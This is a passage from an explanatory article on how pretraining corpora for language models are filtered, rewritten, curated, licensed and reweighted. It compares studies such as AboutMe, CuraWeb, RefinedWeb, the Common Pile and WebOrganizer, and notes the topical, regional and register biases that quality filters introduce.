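All the schools used the same website template, so the sample leaves out schools with no site and those with the money to build their own. The study also did not train a model on the selected text. It shows that the score measures how similar a text is to a few chosen sources, and that this similarity varies with the writer's background, though only modestly with any single factor.

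Two years later, in *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) compared ten filters on a much larger sample of 10.3 million English-language websites that had a page describing their owner. They extracted each owner's interests, occupation and country, then ran every filter on one other page chosen at random from each site. For the filters that give a score, they looked at which pages survived if a developer kept only the top tenth, and which disappeared if the developer dropped only the bottom tenth.

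| Filter favours pages that resemble | Topic it keeps most often (average 10%) | Topic it drops most often (average 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | News and media, 27% | Homes, 21% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | News and media, 32% | Real estate, 20% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News and media, 28% | Blogs, 21% |
| Wikipedia, judged by a classifier | Universities and research, 26% | Cleaning services, 22% |
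| Wikipedia, judged by perplexity | Law, 24% | Women's fashion, 24% |
| English, judged by fastText | Blogs, 22% | Women's fashion, 21% |

Blogs ranked highest under the language identifier and lowest under a quality classifier. Even the topic rankings of the two filters based on Wikipedia correlated only weakly, at 0.38. The perplexity filter's ranking correlated much more closely with the language identifier's, at 0.86.

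Occupations followed the same pattern as topics. The classifier based on Reddit links put 43% of game developers' pages in its top tenth and 31% of home inspectors' pages in its bottom tenth. DeepMind's Gopher rules, which use fixed limits, removed 42% of jewellery designers' pages but 16% of counsellors' pages. Many of the design and fashion pages probably relied on pictures, so little was left after text extraction.

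Lucy and colleagues found that the Gopher rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', largely because shops and companies publish short, repetitive pages. They had expected the filters to favour organisations, which can afford editors.

Location mattered most for the language identifiers. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from eastern Asia as one from northern Europe. Topic explained part of the difference, since 29% of the eastern Asian sites sold equipment and similar products. But Asian pages still scored lowest after the researchers allowed for topic and length. Some of these pages had the same text in two languages, and others were full of local names that the identifiers did not recognise as English.

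The real losses for multilingual pages are probably larger than the researchers measured, because they had already excluded pages with a low English score and tested each filter alone, whereas developers use several in a row. They also pointed out that some authors may prefer to have their pages removed because they don't want a company to train on the text.

### How one cut-off becomes a quota

A filter changes the share of each kind of text in a simple way:

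*share after filtering = share before × (retention rate for that kind of text ÷ overall retention rate)*

If a developer keeps the tenth of pages most similar to those linked from Reddit, and 32% of news pages pass, the share of news in the corpus becomes 3.2 times as large. This increase results from the example pages and the cut-off rather than a deliberate choice, but it acts as an unstated quota.

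A filter can score one kind of text lower than another even when both are equally useful. Suppose a crawl contains 10,000 tutorials and 10,000 forum threads. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, but tutorials average 0.6 and threads 0.5 because the examples of good text used to train the classifier contained little slang or conversation. The score is an equally good guide to usefulness within each group, so a thread that scores 0.1 above the thread average is as useful as a tutorial that scores 0.1 above the tutorial average.

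| Cut-off | Tutorials kept | Threads kept | Threads as a share of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 0.55 | 6,915 | 3,085 | 31% |
| 0.65 | 3,085 | 668 | 18% |
| 0.75 | 668 | 62 | 8% |

A stricter cut-off skews the result further toward tutorials. At 0.65, the filter drops 2,417 threads that are as useful as tutorials it keeps. Setting the cut-off at 0.65 for tutorials and 0.55 for threads would keep 3,085 of each.

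The planners of the British National Corpus set a written target of 25% imaginative writing among the written texts, so critics could dispute the figure and users could see that the corpus fell short of it. A filter cut-off of 0.65 also determines the proportions of each kind of text, but even when the developer publishes the cut-off, readers cannot work out these proportions without the scores for each kind. The proportions also change whenever the developer changes the examples or the cut-off.

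Kinds of text can differ in how useful they are for a given model, and a developer may be glad to lose most cleaning-service pages. But the retention rates reflect both usefulness and accidental features such as pronouns, page length and the number of symbols.

### How standard rules treat technical text

The clearest losses are pages with many symbols. A widely used rule drops a page if less than 80% of its characters are letters, because garbled pages are full of other characters. The rule can also drop useful pages with many equations, since equations contain few letters. For example, only 4 of the 19 non-space characters in "x² + 3x − 10 = (x + 5)(x − 2)" are letters.

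*CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, measured the effect of such rules on 39.1 billion English documents from Common Crawl. The standard rules kept 32.6% of them. The researchers deleted five rules and loosened three, for example lowering the minimum share of letters from 80% to 26% and the minimum length from about 50 words to 25. They also exempted documents that a classifier had labelled as mathematics, science or code. This version kept 87.3% of the documents. In a sample, about 90% of the documents it removed deserved removal, and it kept 90% to 95% of the good ones.

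Much of the extra text was poor, and later steps removed it. Filtering with a model that scored writing, coherence, completeness and safety cut the collection from 34.2 to 23.2 billion documents. Two rounds of duplicate removal, one based on shared wording and the other on similar meaning, then cut it to 6.4 billion. Finally, the team dropped documents with little information and sampled from the rest.

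The CuraWeb team labelled every document with one of 26 subjects before filtering, so they could follow the mix from step to step. They summarised it with entropy, which measures how evenly a collection is spread:

*entropy = the sum, over all subjects, of share × log₂(1 ÷ share)*

Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally sized subjects that would have the same entropy, which is more intuitive. With 26 equally sized subjects, it would be 26.

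| After this step | Equivalent number of equal subjects | Science and technology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface rules | 21.4 | 19.7% | 1.7% |
| Model that scores the writing | 21.5 | 20.4% | 1.7% |
| Duplicates by wording | 21.5 | 25.1% | 1.8% |
| Duplicates by meaning | 21.4 | 19.5% | 1.5% |
| Filter for informative content | 20.1 | 30.5% | 2.7% |
| Final sampling | 19.6 | 33.6% | 3.8% |

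By the same measure, raw Common Crawl has the equivalent of 21.7 equally sized subjects, DCLM 19.8, and FineWeb-Edu 13.3. FineWeb-Edu's three largest subjects make up 48.2% of it, compared with 26.5% in CuraWeb.

Removing duplicates by meaning hardly changed the entropy but lowered the share of science and technology by more than five percentage points. The document counts suggest that this subject made up about half of the 1.55 billion documents removed in that step. Technical documents share a lot of terminology, so a program that compares meanings easily mistakes two of them for copies. Li and colleagues anticipated this and required several close matches before deleting a document. Even so, 28% of the deletions in the most similar group were mistakes, down from 37.5% without that safeguard.

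Entropy over subjects also does not measure register, because a leaflet on diabetes and a patient's diary both count as health. The writing-quality model removed documents about online communities and games at well above the average rate, mostly because the text was fragmentary or disorderly, which is how people often write to each other.

Models with 3 billion parameters, each trained on 200 billion tokens, averaged 48.1% on ten benchmarks with CuraWeb, 46.2% with DCLM and 44.3% with FineWeb-Edu. CuraWeb's lead over DCLM was about the same at one trillion tokens. The gains were largest in school mathematics and general knowledge, which fits the rise in technical text, but DCLM scored higher on three of the ten benchmarks. CuraWeb differs from the other two corpora at every step, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the looser rules.

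### Separate filters for each domain

Reflection went further than exempting technical pages from some of the rules and built a separate set of rules for each domain of its web text. Before applying any quality filter, it split the text into mathematics, code, science, other English and other languages (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

To choose the rules, they had a language model score a few thousand documents per domain from 0 to 4. They then rated each possible rule by the quality it gained for the text it cost:

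*filter efficiency = (average score of the text kept − average score of all the text) ÷ share of tokens removed*

Removing documents at random has an expected efficiency of zero. In an invented example, the rule about the share of letters removes 20% of the tokens from ordinary English pages and raises their average score from 1.5 to 1.8, for an efficiency of 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5. In mathematics pages, the same rule removes half the tokens and lowers the average from 2.0 to 1.9, because it removes the pages with the most equations, which were the best ones. Its efficiency there is −0.1 ÷ 0.5 = −0.2.

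A program tried large numbers of rules with one or two conditions and ranked them by efficiency. People read examples of what the top-ranked rules would keep and drop, picked one rule, and repeated the search on the remaining text until no rule was worth adding. For three of the domains, a trained classifier then made a second pass. The table gives the results in trillions of tokens.

| Web text | After removing near-duplicates | After the rules | After the classifier | Share kept |
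|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.30 | none used | 55% |
| Code | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 39% |
| Science | 3.99 | 3.38 | 2.29 | 57% |
| Other English | 46.96 | 14.87 | 6.69 | 14% |

The team then ran the standard Gopher-style rules over the technical web text in Beam's final training mixture. The rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each of the three domains. In total, that is about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of the distinct text Beam trained on.

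The test measures how much two sets of filters disagree about text that one of them had already approved, not how much worse a model would be without those tokens. But the amount is large compared with DCLM's entire filtered dataset, which holds 3.8 trillion tokens.

Widely used classifiers also did poorly in Reflection's tests. Reflection measured how often a classifier scored a good page above a bad one, using a small set of pages that people had picked as clearly good or clearly bad. The set was deliberately difficult, with cases such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. DCLM's classifier was right 65% of the time and FineWeb-Edu's 52%, compared with 91% for Reflection's own and 50% for guessing. Training gave firmer evidence. Models trained on text selected by DCLM's classifier would have needed about 35% more computation to predict general web pages as well as models trained on Reflection's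 selection.

Separate filters protect only the domains that someone thought to separate. Beam's "other English" domain holds fiction, news, forums, recipes and legal advice, and one set of rules and one classifier cut it to a seventh of its size. The cut-off therefore still implicitly sets how much of each kind of text remains in that domain. FineWeb2 has the same limitation because all registers within a language share one cut-off.

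### Rewriting rejected pages

A developer can also try to repair a bad page. *Recycling the Web* tested this on pages that had passed basic rules. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 identified each page's purpose and then wrote an improved version. A classifier picked the best tenth of the new versions, which the researchers added to the best tenth of the original pages.

The starting pool was kept small enough that the models would have to train on the best original pages four times, to imitate a shortage of good text. The table gives the scores on DCLM's Core measure.

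| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 10% of original pages | 28.9 | 36.2 | 42.0 |
| Best 20% of original pages | 28.2 | 36.3 | not tested |
| Best 10% of rewritten pages only | 27.0 | 31.7 | not tested |
| Best 10% of each | 29.9 | 37.5 | 44.5 |
| Best 10% from a pool twice as large | 29.4 | 36.9 | 42.5 |

The 3-billion-parameter result for the combination uses 60% original and 40% rewritten text; an equal split scored 36.4. At every model size, adding rewritten pages helped at least as much as doubling the supply of web pages. The advantage is close to the normal variation between runs at 1 and 3 billion parameters but clear at 7 billion, where the MMLU score rose from 32.6% to 44.7%.

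About 82% of the added documents were rewritten from pages that the usual filter would have rejected. The classifier's score for an original page was only weakly correlated with the score of its rewritten version (0.18), which could mean that many rejected pages held good material in poor prose. However, when a page was short or only listed products, the rewriting model, Llama, tended to write new content, so some of the gain probably came from Llama's training data rather than the web pages.

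Rewriting recovers a page's subject more easily than its register. A forum thread rewritten as a clear explanation has a better chance of passing the classifier, but it no longer shows how people talk in forums. The classifier that chose the rewritten pages used the same examples of good text as DCLM's classifier, so the process applied the same preference twice. The rewritten text also had a less varied vocabulary than the original web pages. Rewriting with a model of this size takes a lot of compute, although a developer can reuse the text for several models.

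Keeping more of the original wording avoids some of these problems. Atlantic-CC did this and got a much larger yield than DCLM from the same pages.

### The case for a smaller, cleaner set

Developers who filter strictly can answer that a model's training budget is limited, so each token should teach it as much as possible. The results for original pages in *Recycling the Web* give them some support. Models trained on the best 10% of pages scored about as well as those trained on the best 20%, even though training repeated the smaller set twice as often. DCLM's own tests showed a clearer advantage for the stricter cut-off.

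These scores come from question-and-answer tests in standard English, so they would not fall if a model became worse at reading African American English or family chat. They therefore cannot show whether the discarded text was useless. Strict filtering has hurt performance on informal writing where researchers have tested it. For example, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted Reddit posts worse than one trained on FineWeb.

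The advantage also shrinks as training runs grow. Reflection divided its English web text into twenty tiers of equal size by quality and trained models on different numbers of them. The top three tiers gave the best result in the smallest runs, and the top six did in the largest. Beam's final training run was much larger than any of these tests, so the team kept nine tiers, or 45% of the text.

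## Do models learn better from curated sources or from filtered web text?

Besides adjusting filters, a developer can train on curated sources. Researchers were comparing curated and web text well before large language models existed.

### Web pages against newspapers

Liu and Curran (2006), in *Web Text Corpus for Natural Language Processing*, collected 10 billion words of English web text, starting from sites in the Open Directory, a catalogue that human editors had sorted by topic. They compared it with Gigaword, about 2 billion words of newspaper text.

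In one test, a program had to choose between words that people often confuse, such as "weather" and "whether". It picked the one that had occurred most often in its training text between the same two neighbouring words. If that gave no answer, it looked at the left neighbour alone, then the right, and finally chose the more common word. The table shows how often it was correct on articles from the *Wall Street Journal* and on the Brown Corpus.

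| Training text | *Wall Street Journal* | Brown Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers, 2 billion words | 96.1% | 94.6% |
| Web, 2 billion words | 94.1% | 94.8% |
| Web, 10 billion words | 95.1% | 95.4% |

Newspaper text gave the best results on newspaper articles, even compared with five times as much web text. On the more varied Brown Corpus, newspaper and web text did about equally well at the same size, and the larger web corpus did better. The web text contained roughly twice as many misspellings as the newspapers, but these made up less than 1% of the dictionary words.

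The other test used 2 billion words each of newspaper and web text. For each of 300 nouns, a program listed the 200 words that occurred in the most similar contexts, and Liu and Curran checked the list against four published thesauruses. Each correct synonym scored 1 divided by its position in the list, so synonyms in positions 3, 5 and 28 would score 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/28, or 0.569. The average scores were almost the same, at 1.86 for newspapers and 1.81 for the web.

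Scores for individual words differed far more. "Chain" scored 0.224 with newspapers and 3.139 with web text, because newspapers wrote mostly about chain stores, while web pages also described necklaces. "Home" scored 2.306 with newspapers and 0.523 with web text, where phrases such as "home page" put "page", "loan" and "contact" at the top of the list. An average over many test items can therefore hide large differences in what models learn from two corpora.

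### The Pile and RefinedWeb

The Pile, an open collection from 2020, became the best-known curated corpus for training language models. It contains about 340 billion tokens from 22 sources, including books, technical articles and online conversations. Only 18% of it came from general web crawls. Many developers at the time believed that a good model needed this kind of mixture.

Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) tested that belief in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*. They built the dataset for the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon models by cleaning Common Crawl with rules based on surface features of the text and strict deduplication, which left 5 trillion tokens. They didn't use a quality classifier because they feared it would add biases. They also blocked Wikipedia, large archives of research papers and other popular curated sources, because they expected developers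 to add these separately. Training on RefinedWeb therefore tests how well a model can learn from ordinary web pages without those sources.

"The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM" compares models trained on The Pile, a largely curated corpus, with models trained on RefinedWeb, a corpus of filtered web text. With 1 billion parameters and 27 billion training tokens, models trained on The Pile averaged 53.4% on six tests, and those trained on RefinedWeb averaged 56.2%. Random guessing would score 37.5%. With 3 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens, the scores were 57.9% and 59.8%. At both sizes, models trained on web text that had gone through only text extraction, a blocklist of sites and a language check scored within a point of those trained on The Pile.

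The team also trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of RefinedWeb. These matched OpenAI's GPT-3 models of similar size, although about 40% of GPT-3's training data came from curated sources. To check their methods, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the same number of tokens from The Pile. It did about as well as another group's model trained on The Pile, so an unusual training set-up probably does not explain RefinedWeb's lead.

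### Was the comparison fair?

The models in the small test had the same design and number of training tokens and were evaluated on the same tests, but their corpora had not gone through the same cleaning. The Pile's builders had removed near-duplicates, yet the Falcon team's stricter programs classed another 45% of the text as duplicated.

Penedo and colleagues therefore ran their filters and duplicate removal on the other corpora and trained new 1-billion-parameter models on the results. They had to loosen some rules for The Pile, which would otherwise have lost books and code.

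| Corpus | Score before this cleaning | Score after it | Text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 53.4% | 55.2% | 66% |
| OSCAR, 21.09 release | 55.0% | 55.5% | 28% |
| OSCAR, 22.01 release | 52.7% | 55.4% | 62% |
| C4 | 55.7% | 56.4% | 18% |
| RefinedWeb | 52.7% | 56.2% | 75% |

Cleaning reduced RefinedWeb's lead over The Pile from 2.8 points to 1.0. Almost two thirds of the original gap therefore came from how carefully people had cleaned the text rather than from its source. The spread among all five corpora shrank from 3.0 points to 1.2. The cleaned version of The Pile still had about 116 billion tokens, four times as many as the models needed, so a shortage of text does not explain the remaining gap.

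The evidence on removing duplicates is mixed. Pythia's developers, who built another family of models, found that removing them from The Pile had little effect on scores. The two groups used different programs and trained for different lengths of time, and nobody has settled which difference matters.

The tests also favoured web text. Models had to pick a sensible ending for a short passage, solve everyday practical problems, work out what a pronoun refers to, and answer reading and school science questions. None of the tests involved writing a program, so they did not measure what models learned about programming from the code in The Pile, which took up part of the training run. The experiment is good evidence that a developer does not need curated sources to teach a model everyday knowledge and reasoning, but it provides no evidence about programming or specialist research.

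Falcon's final training mixture contained 84% web text and 16% curated sources, according to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023).

### Choosing sources for their licences

Today the main argument for curated sources is legal and ethical. Most web text is copyrighted, and few authors have agreed to its use in training. Copyright complaints led to takedowns of The Pile itself. *The Common Pile v0.1* tests whether a developer can train a good model using only public domain and openly licensed text.

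The team defined an open licence as one that lets anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose. This rules out licences that forbid commercial use or altered versions. Three earlier collections had similar aims, including *Common Corpus* (2025), which had support from a French state project linked to the Ministry of Culture.

| Collection | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Open License Corpus | 0.85 terabytes | 12 sources, including Hacker News discussions, which have no open licence |
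| KL3M | 3 terabytes | Almost entirely government documents |
| Common Corpus | 7.4 terabytes | Many languages, and so much less English than the Common Pile |
| Common Pile | 7.6 terabytes | 30 sources, mainly in English |

Checking licences is difficult because people often repost copyrighted work and label it as free to use, a practice known as licence laundering. The Common Pile team accepted a source only when confident that the copyright holder had chosen the licence. It rejected OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers that often lists the wrong licence, and a ready-made collection of YouTube transcripts. Common Corpus includes material from OpenAlex and does not record the licence of every document.

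An open licence on a dataset does not make its contents open. FineWeb's licence, for example, covers the collection as a whole, while each page's author keeps the copyright to that page.

The Common Pile does contain some web text. A program searched 52 Common Crawl archives for pages with a Creative Commons licence notice. Because a notice may apply only to one photograph on a page, people checked the 1,000 sites with the most text and kept only those where the licence covered everything. People therefore chose which sites to trust, much as they would choose any other curated source, although a crawler had gathered the pages.

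The team also picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and transcribed 470,000 hours of their openly licensed video with speech recognition. At 150 words a minute, that would be about 4.2 billion words, roughly 400 times the amount of speech in the British National Corpus. But people who post videos are addressing an audience, while the BNC's volunteers recorded themselves talking to family and friends.

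### How models trained on openly licensed text perform

The raw collection was not ready for training. Patents, for example, are its second-largest source, and their wording is repetitive and unlike ordinary English. To produce the Comma dataset, the team filtered each source, removed duplicates across sources, and gave some sources more weight than others.

The Common Pile v0.1 trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from Comma and from several other corpora, in nearly the same set-up that FineWeb's builders used. The models trained on Comma scored higher on every test than those trained on the three other openly licensed collections. Common Corpus was at a disadvantage because the tests were in English and much of its text is not.

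Comma also beat The Pile on most tests. Against FineWeb, the result depended on the subject.

- **School and academic knowledge.** Comma had the best scores of any corpus on MMLU and ARC. The team suggests that its large share of scholarly text may explain this.
- **Everyday common sense.** Comma did clearly worse than FineWeb, OSCAR and The Pile on HellaSwag and on two other tests of practical or common-sense reasoning.

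Researchers have found that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on text about certain topics, such as hobbies and sports, and from certain kinds of site, such as tutorials and personal blogs. Few people publish such writing under an open licence, but web crawls are full of it. Similarly, in Liu and Curran's spelling test, newspaper text gave the best results on newspaper articles.

These scores may slightly overstate Comma's quality. The team raised weight decay, a training setting that discourages very large parameter values, from 0.1 to 0.2 because this gave slightly better results. They thought the higher setting might have helped because the Comma dataset repeats so much text, so a less repetitive corpus might have done better at the original setting. The scores could also understate Comma's quality, because a significant part of it is code and none of these tests measured programming.

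Testing the value of a single source requires training one model with it and another without it. The team did this for a group of question and task datasets, because no other corpus in the comparison deliberately included such material. Removing these datasets hardly changed the scores, apart from a drop on HellaSwag, so practice on test-like questions is unlikely to explain Comma's results. The team did not report the same experiment for books, patents or parliamentary debates, so their individual contributions are unclear.

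The researchers also trained two 7-billion-parameter models and compared them with models of the same size trained on a similar number of tokens.

| Model | Training tokens | Rivals trained on unlicensed text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-1T | 1 trillion | Llama 1, MPT, RPJ-INCITE and others | Best on more than half the tests and far ahead on programming, but behind on HellaSwag and PIQA, a test of practical reasoning |
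| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 trillion | Llama 2, OLMo Twin, DeepSeek LLM | Competitive overall, and especially strong on MMLU and programming |

This comparison is weaker evidence about data than the small test, because the rival models came from different groups with their own training methods and date from 2023 and 2024. It does show that a developer restricted to openly licensed text could match good models of that period with the same training budget.

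### Running out of curated text

Modern training runs use far more text than the Comma models did. The Comma team compared their models with Qwen3 8B, which Alibaba had trained on 36 trillion tokens, 18 to 36 times as many. Qwen3 8B did better than both Comma models on most tests, but with such a large difference in training, the gap is weak evidence about the effect of licensing. It does raise the question of whether there is enough openly licensed text for a run of that length.

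At about four bytes per token, the Common Pile's 7.6 terabytes come to roughly 1.9 trillion tokens before filtering. Training a model on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about eight passes over the whole collection. Training the 2-trillion-token Comma model already took up to 16 passes over some sources, and the team expected that a mixture designed for that many tokens would have done better.

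The case for curated sources depends largely on how much repetition a model can tolerate. Penedo and colleagues cite experiments in which a hundred copies of a text harmed a model with 1 billion parameters, while a few copies might be enough to harm one with 175 billion. The Common Pile team cites other work in which repeating good text was better than adding bad text. Both can be true, because the effect of repetition depends on the size of the model and the quality of the text that would replace the repeats. Better filtering weakens the argument for repetition by improving the web text a developer could use instead.

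### Old books and scanning errors

The 983,004 Harvard volumes in Institutional Books average about 246,000 tokens each, but the whole collection, used once, would fill only 1.6% of a 15-trillion-token training run. The books are still valuable because they are much longer than most web pages. Zittrain and colleagues worked with Google Books to retrieve the volumes, with unrestricted gifts from Microsoft and OpenAI.

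Public-domain books are also old. When the Common Pile team gathered its text in late 2024, US copyright had expired on books published before 1929. Those books contain nothing about the Second World War or electronic computers, and a model trained only on them would learn outdated science and social attitudes as if they were current. The Common Pile adds open textbooks, recent open-access books and research papers, which improve coverage of science and education much more than of modern novels, since few novelists openly license their work.

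Most old books also reach a training corpus through optical character recognition, software that turns a picture of a page into text. It makes mistakes, such as reading "the" as "tbe". To find badly damaged documents, the Common Pile team used a table of how common each word is in a trillion-word collection. A simple version of such a score is

*score = sum of log₁₀(probability of each word) ÷ number of words*

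Suppose "the" has a probability of 1 in 20 and contributes about −1.3, while "tbe" has a probability of 1 in 100 million and contributes −8. With invented but plausible values for the other words, "the ship left the harbour" scores about −3.0 and "tbe ship left tbe harbour" about −5.7. The filter drops a document full of such errors because its score falls below the cut-off.

The method treats each word separately, so it can miss scrambled word order. If the software reads straight across a page with two columns, the sentences become nonsense but every word is still common. Unusual vocabulary also lowers the score, which could affect the Common Pile's books from the Biodiversity Heritage Library because they are full of Latin names for plants and animals. Text from a trusted library therefore still needs an automatic filter, and the filter can make the same kinds of mistakes as it does on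 web pages.

### Choosing sources for their political content

People who choose the sources for a corpus can also choose which viewpoints it includes. China's government encourages the use of officially approved training text, and its Chinese Internet Basic Corpus is the best-known example. The Cyber Security Association of China released the first version in December 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Chinese Basic AI Corpus*.

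Version 4.0 followed on 15 September 2026. IT之家's *中文互联网基础语料 4.0 发布* (2026), a technology news report on the association's announcement, describes 120 gigabytes of text that users can obtain after registering and passing an identity check. The association worked with companies including Baidu, iFlytek and the question-and-answer site Zhihu, under the guidance of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The association called the data "high-quality" and "trusted", but did not explain in the announcement how the partners had chosen the text or what they had left out.

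Other official documents indicate that political selection is likely. CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, contains a draft standard for training data. Its definition of safety covers physical harm and disinformation, but also criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China. China issued a final version in April 2025, but CSET had not found its full text publicly available when it published the translation. In June 2026, 人民网's *主流价值语料生态联盟召开工作会* (2026), on the *People's Daily* website, reported a meeting of an alliance devoted to corpora of "mainstream values".

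None of this shows which texts the Basic Corpus excludes. Cowhig (2026), in *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure*, wrote only that ideologically suspect material "may be filtered out". To confirm this, researchers would have to compare the finished corpus with the partners' source text, just as researchers had to rebuild C4 to find out what its banned-word list removed.

The official corpus is also small. *CCI4.0* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an unrelated dataset with a similar name, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. That dataset includes 5.2 terabytes of Chinese web text, about 43 times as much as the official corpus. Simply adding the official corpus to such a collection would change the mixture very little. The official corpus would have more influence if developers gave it extra weight, or if regulators treated its use as evidence of compliance.

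An ordinary crawl of Chinese web pages already reflects both state media, which publish a great deal on the open web, and censorship, which removes posts from Chinese sites. Avoiding the official corpus would therefore not make a model's Chinese training text politically neutral.

### What developers mix today

Since RefinedWeb, open training mixtures have tended to be mostly web text with curated sources added. The table gives the share from web crawls in five mixtures, measured by disk space for CCI4.0 and by amount of text for the others.

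| Mixture | Year | Size | Share from web crawls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 300 billion tokens | 60% |
| The Pile | 2020 | 340 billion tokens | 18% |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 780 billion tokens | 27% |
| Falcon | 2023 | 3.5 trillion tokens | 84% |
| CCI4.0 | 2025 | 35 terabytes | about 79% |

Liu and colleagues combined their Chinese web text with 22.5 terabytes of English pages from Nemotron-CC, then added mathematics, encyclopedias, research papers and code. Hall (2026) writes in *There is no posttraining data commons* that open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron and his own group's Marin still take the vast majority of their pretraining data from public collections, including Common Crawl, Wikipedia, open-source code and research papers. He adds that the largest companies seem to have moved to their own crawlers.

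Much of the growth in web text's share of training data comes from larger training runs. If a developer has 300 billion tokens of good curated text, one pass through it fills 30% of a 1-trillion-token run but only 2% of a 15-trillion-token run. To keep the share at 30%, the model would have to train on the same text 15 times. Developers could have chosen mostly web text for this reason alone, even if models trained on The Pile had outperformed those trained on RefinedWeb.

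Experiments support some of the additions better than others. Comma's results suggest that scholarly sources and code help on tests of academic knowledge and programming. The experiment on web tables, in which the right pages raised accuracy from about 1% to 12%, is stronger evidence because the researchers deliberately changed that part of the data. Adding all of Wikipedia when a crawl contains only some of it doesn't need an experiment to justify it, although the best number of times to repeat it is a separate question.

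Other choices, including the use of books, are based more on habit. Developers commonly show a model its curated sources up to five times as often as their size would imply. The Comma team measured the quality of its larger sources by training a small model on each, but assumed that the smaller ones were good and repeated them six times per trillion tokens. Books offer long, carefully edited texts that crawls mostly lack, but none of these comparisons varied the share of books alone. Researchers' tests of small models also leave out very long documents, where books would be most likely to help.

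## Can the shares of different kinds of text be set after a crawl?

A developer can change the mix of a finished crawl by sampling some kinds of text more often than others, which is called reweighting. A program labels every document with a category, and the developer measures each category's share of the corpus, *p*. The developer then chooses a target share, *q*, and samples documents from that category with the weight

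*weight = q ÷ p*

Suppose fiction makes up 1% of a corpus of one trillion tokens and the target is 10%. Fiction gets a weight of 10 and everything else gets 90 ÷ 99, or about 0.91, so a page of fiction is 11 times as likely to be drawn as any other page. But the corpus still contains only 10 billion tokens of fiction, so the developer has to use a smaller corpus, repeat the fiction, or do some of both.

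| Choice | Fiction | Other text | Total | Passes over the fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use each text once | 10 billion | 90 billion | 100 billion | 1 |
| Repeat the fiction a little | 40 billion | 360 billion | 400 billion | 4 |
| Keep the full trillion | 100 billion | 900 billion | 1 trillion | 10 |

The first choice leaves 90% of the crawl unused, and the last makes the model train on every story ten times. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which up to about four passes over a dataset worked as well as new text, with diminishing returns after that. These results favour something like the middle row.

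Reweighting also does little for text that a crawl almost entirely lacks, such as everyday conversation.

### Labelling pages by topic and format

Before reweighting a crawl, someone has to define the categories and train a program to apply them. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) did both in *Organize the Web*. Their system, WebOrganizer, gives each page one of 24 topics, such as health or travel, and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial, personal blog or creative writing. The formats are closer than the topics to what linguists call registers.

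The team started from existing web directories and had Llama 3.1, a language model with 405 billion parameters, label sample pages. They read the results and revised the categories. For example, the model often had trouble telling comment sections from discussion forums, so the team merged the two. They also put rare kinds of page into larger categories, so recipes count as tutorials.

Labelling a whole crawl with such a large model would cost too much, so the team trained classifiers with 140 million parameters to imitate it, first on a million labels from a cheaper Llama model and then on 80,000 from the large one. These classifiers labelled a cleaned corpus of 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl.

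On pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, about four fifths of the total, the classifiers chose the same topic as the large model 93.5% of the time and the same format 91.8% of the time. For the format they handled worst, agreement was 80.5%. Agreement is probably lower on the pages where the large model was less confident. These figures do not measure agreement with human readers. The large model changed 2% to 3% of its answers when the team shuffled the order of the options and examples in its instructions.

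Small classification errors matter more when a developer increases the share of a rare category. Suppose 1% of a corpus is fiction, and a classifier finds 85% of it but also labels 0.5% of everything else as fiction. About 1.35% of the corpus then carries the fiction label, and more than a third of that is something else. If the developer raises the labelled text to 10% of training, real fiction will reach only about 6.5%, and the share of mislabelled pages will rise too.

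### What rebalancing did to test scores

Wettig and colleagues selected 29 billion tokens from the 200-billion-token corpus in several ways and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each selection. The table gives average scores on nine question-answering tests. For the selection in the last column, they set target shares for topics and formats, using a method described below.

| How the team picked pages | Shares left as they fell | Shares set by topic and format |
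|---|---|---|
| At random | 51.6% | 54.6% |
| By FineWeb-Edu's classifier | 54.2% | 56.2% |
| By DCLM's classifier | 55.1% | 56.1% |

Changing the shares of topics and formats, without judging individual pages, did about as well as FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Setting only the topic shares gave 53.7% and setting only the format shares gave 53.4%, so topic and format labels each contributed a separate gain.

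Combining set shares with a classifier worked even better. The team took the highest-scoring pages within each category until the category reached its target, so each category had its own cut-off. A single cut-off determines the shares of different kinds of text without anyone choosing them. FineWeb-Edu's classifier alone had lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, the test of plausible endings, from 57.5% to 56.0%. Using the classifier with set shares raised accuracy to 62.5%.

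The team also tested how much of a classifier's benefit comes from the mix of topics and formats it selects. They measured that mix for each classifier, then sampled pages at random in the same proportions. This recovered 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain but only 35% of DCLM's. FineWeb-Edu's classifier therefore works largely by changing the corpus's topics and formats, while DCLM's does more to pick the better pages within each category.

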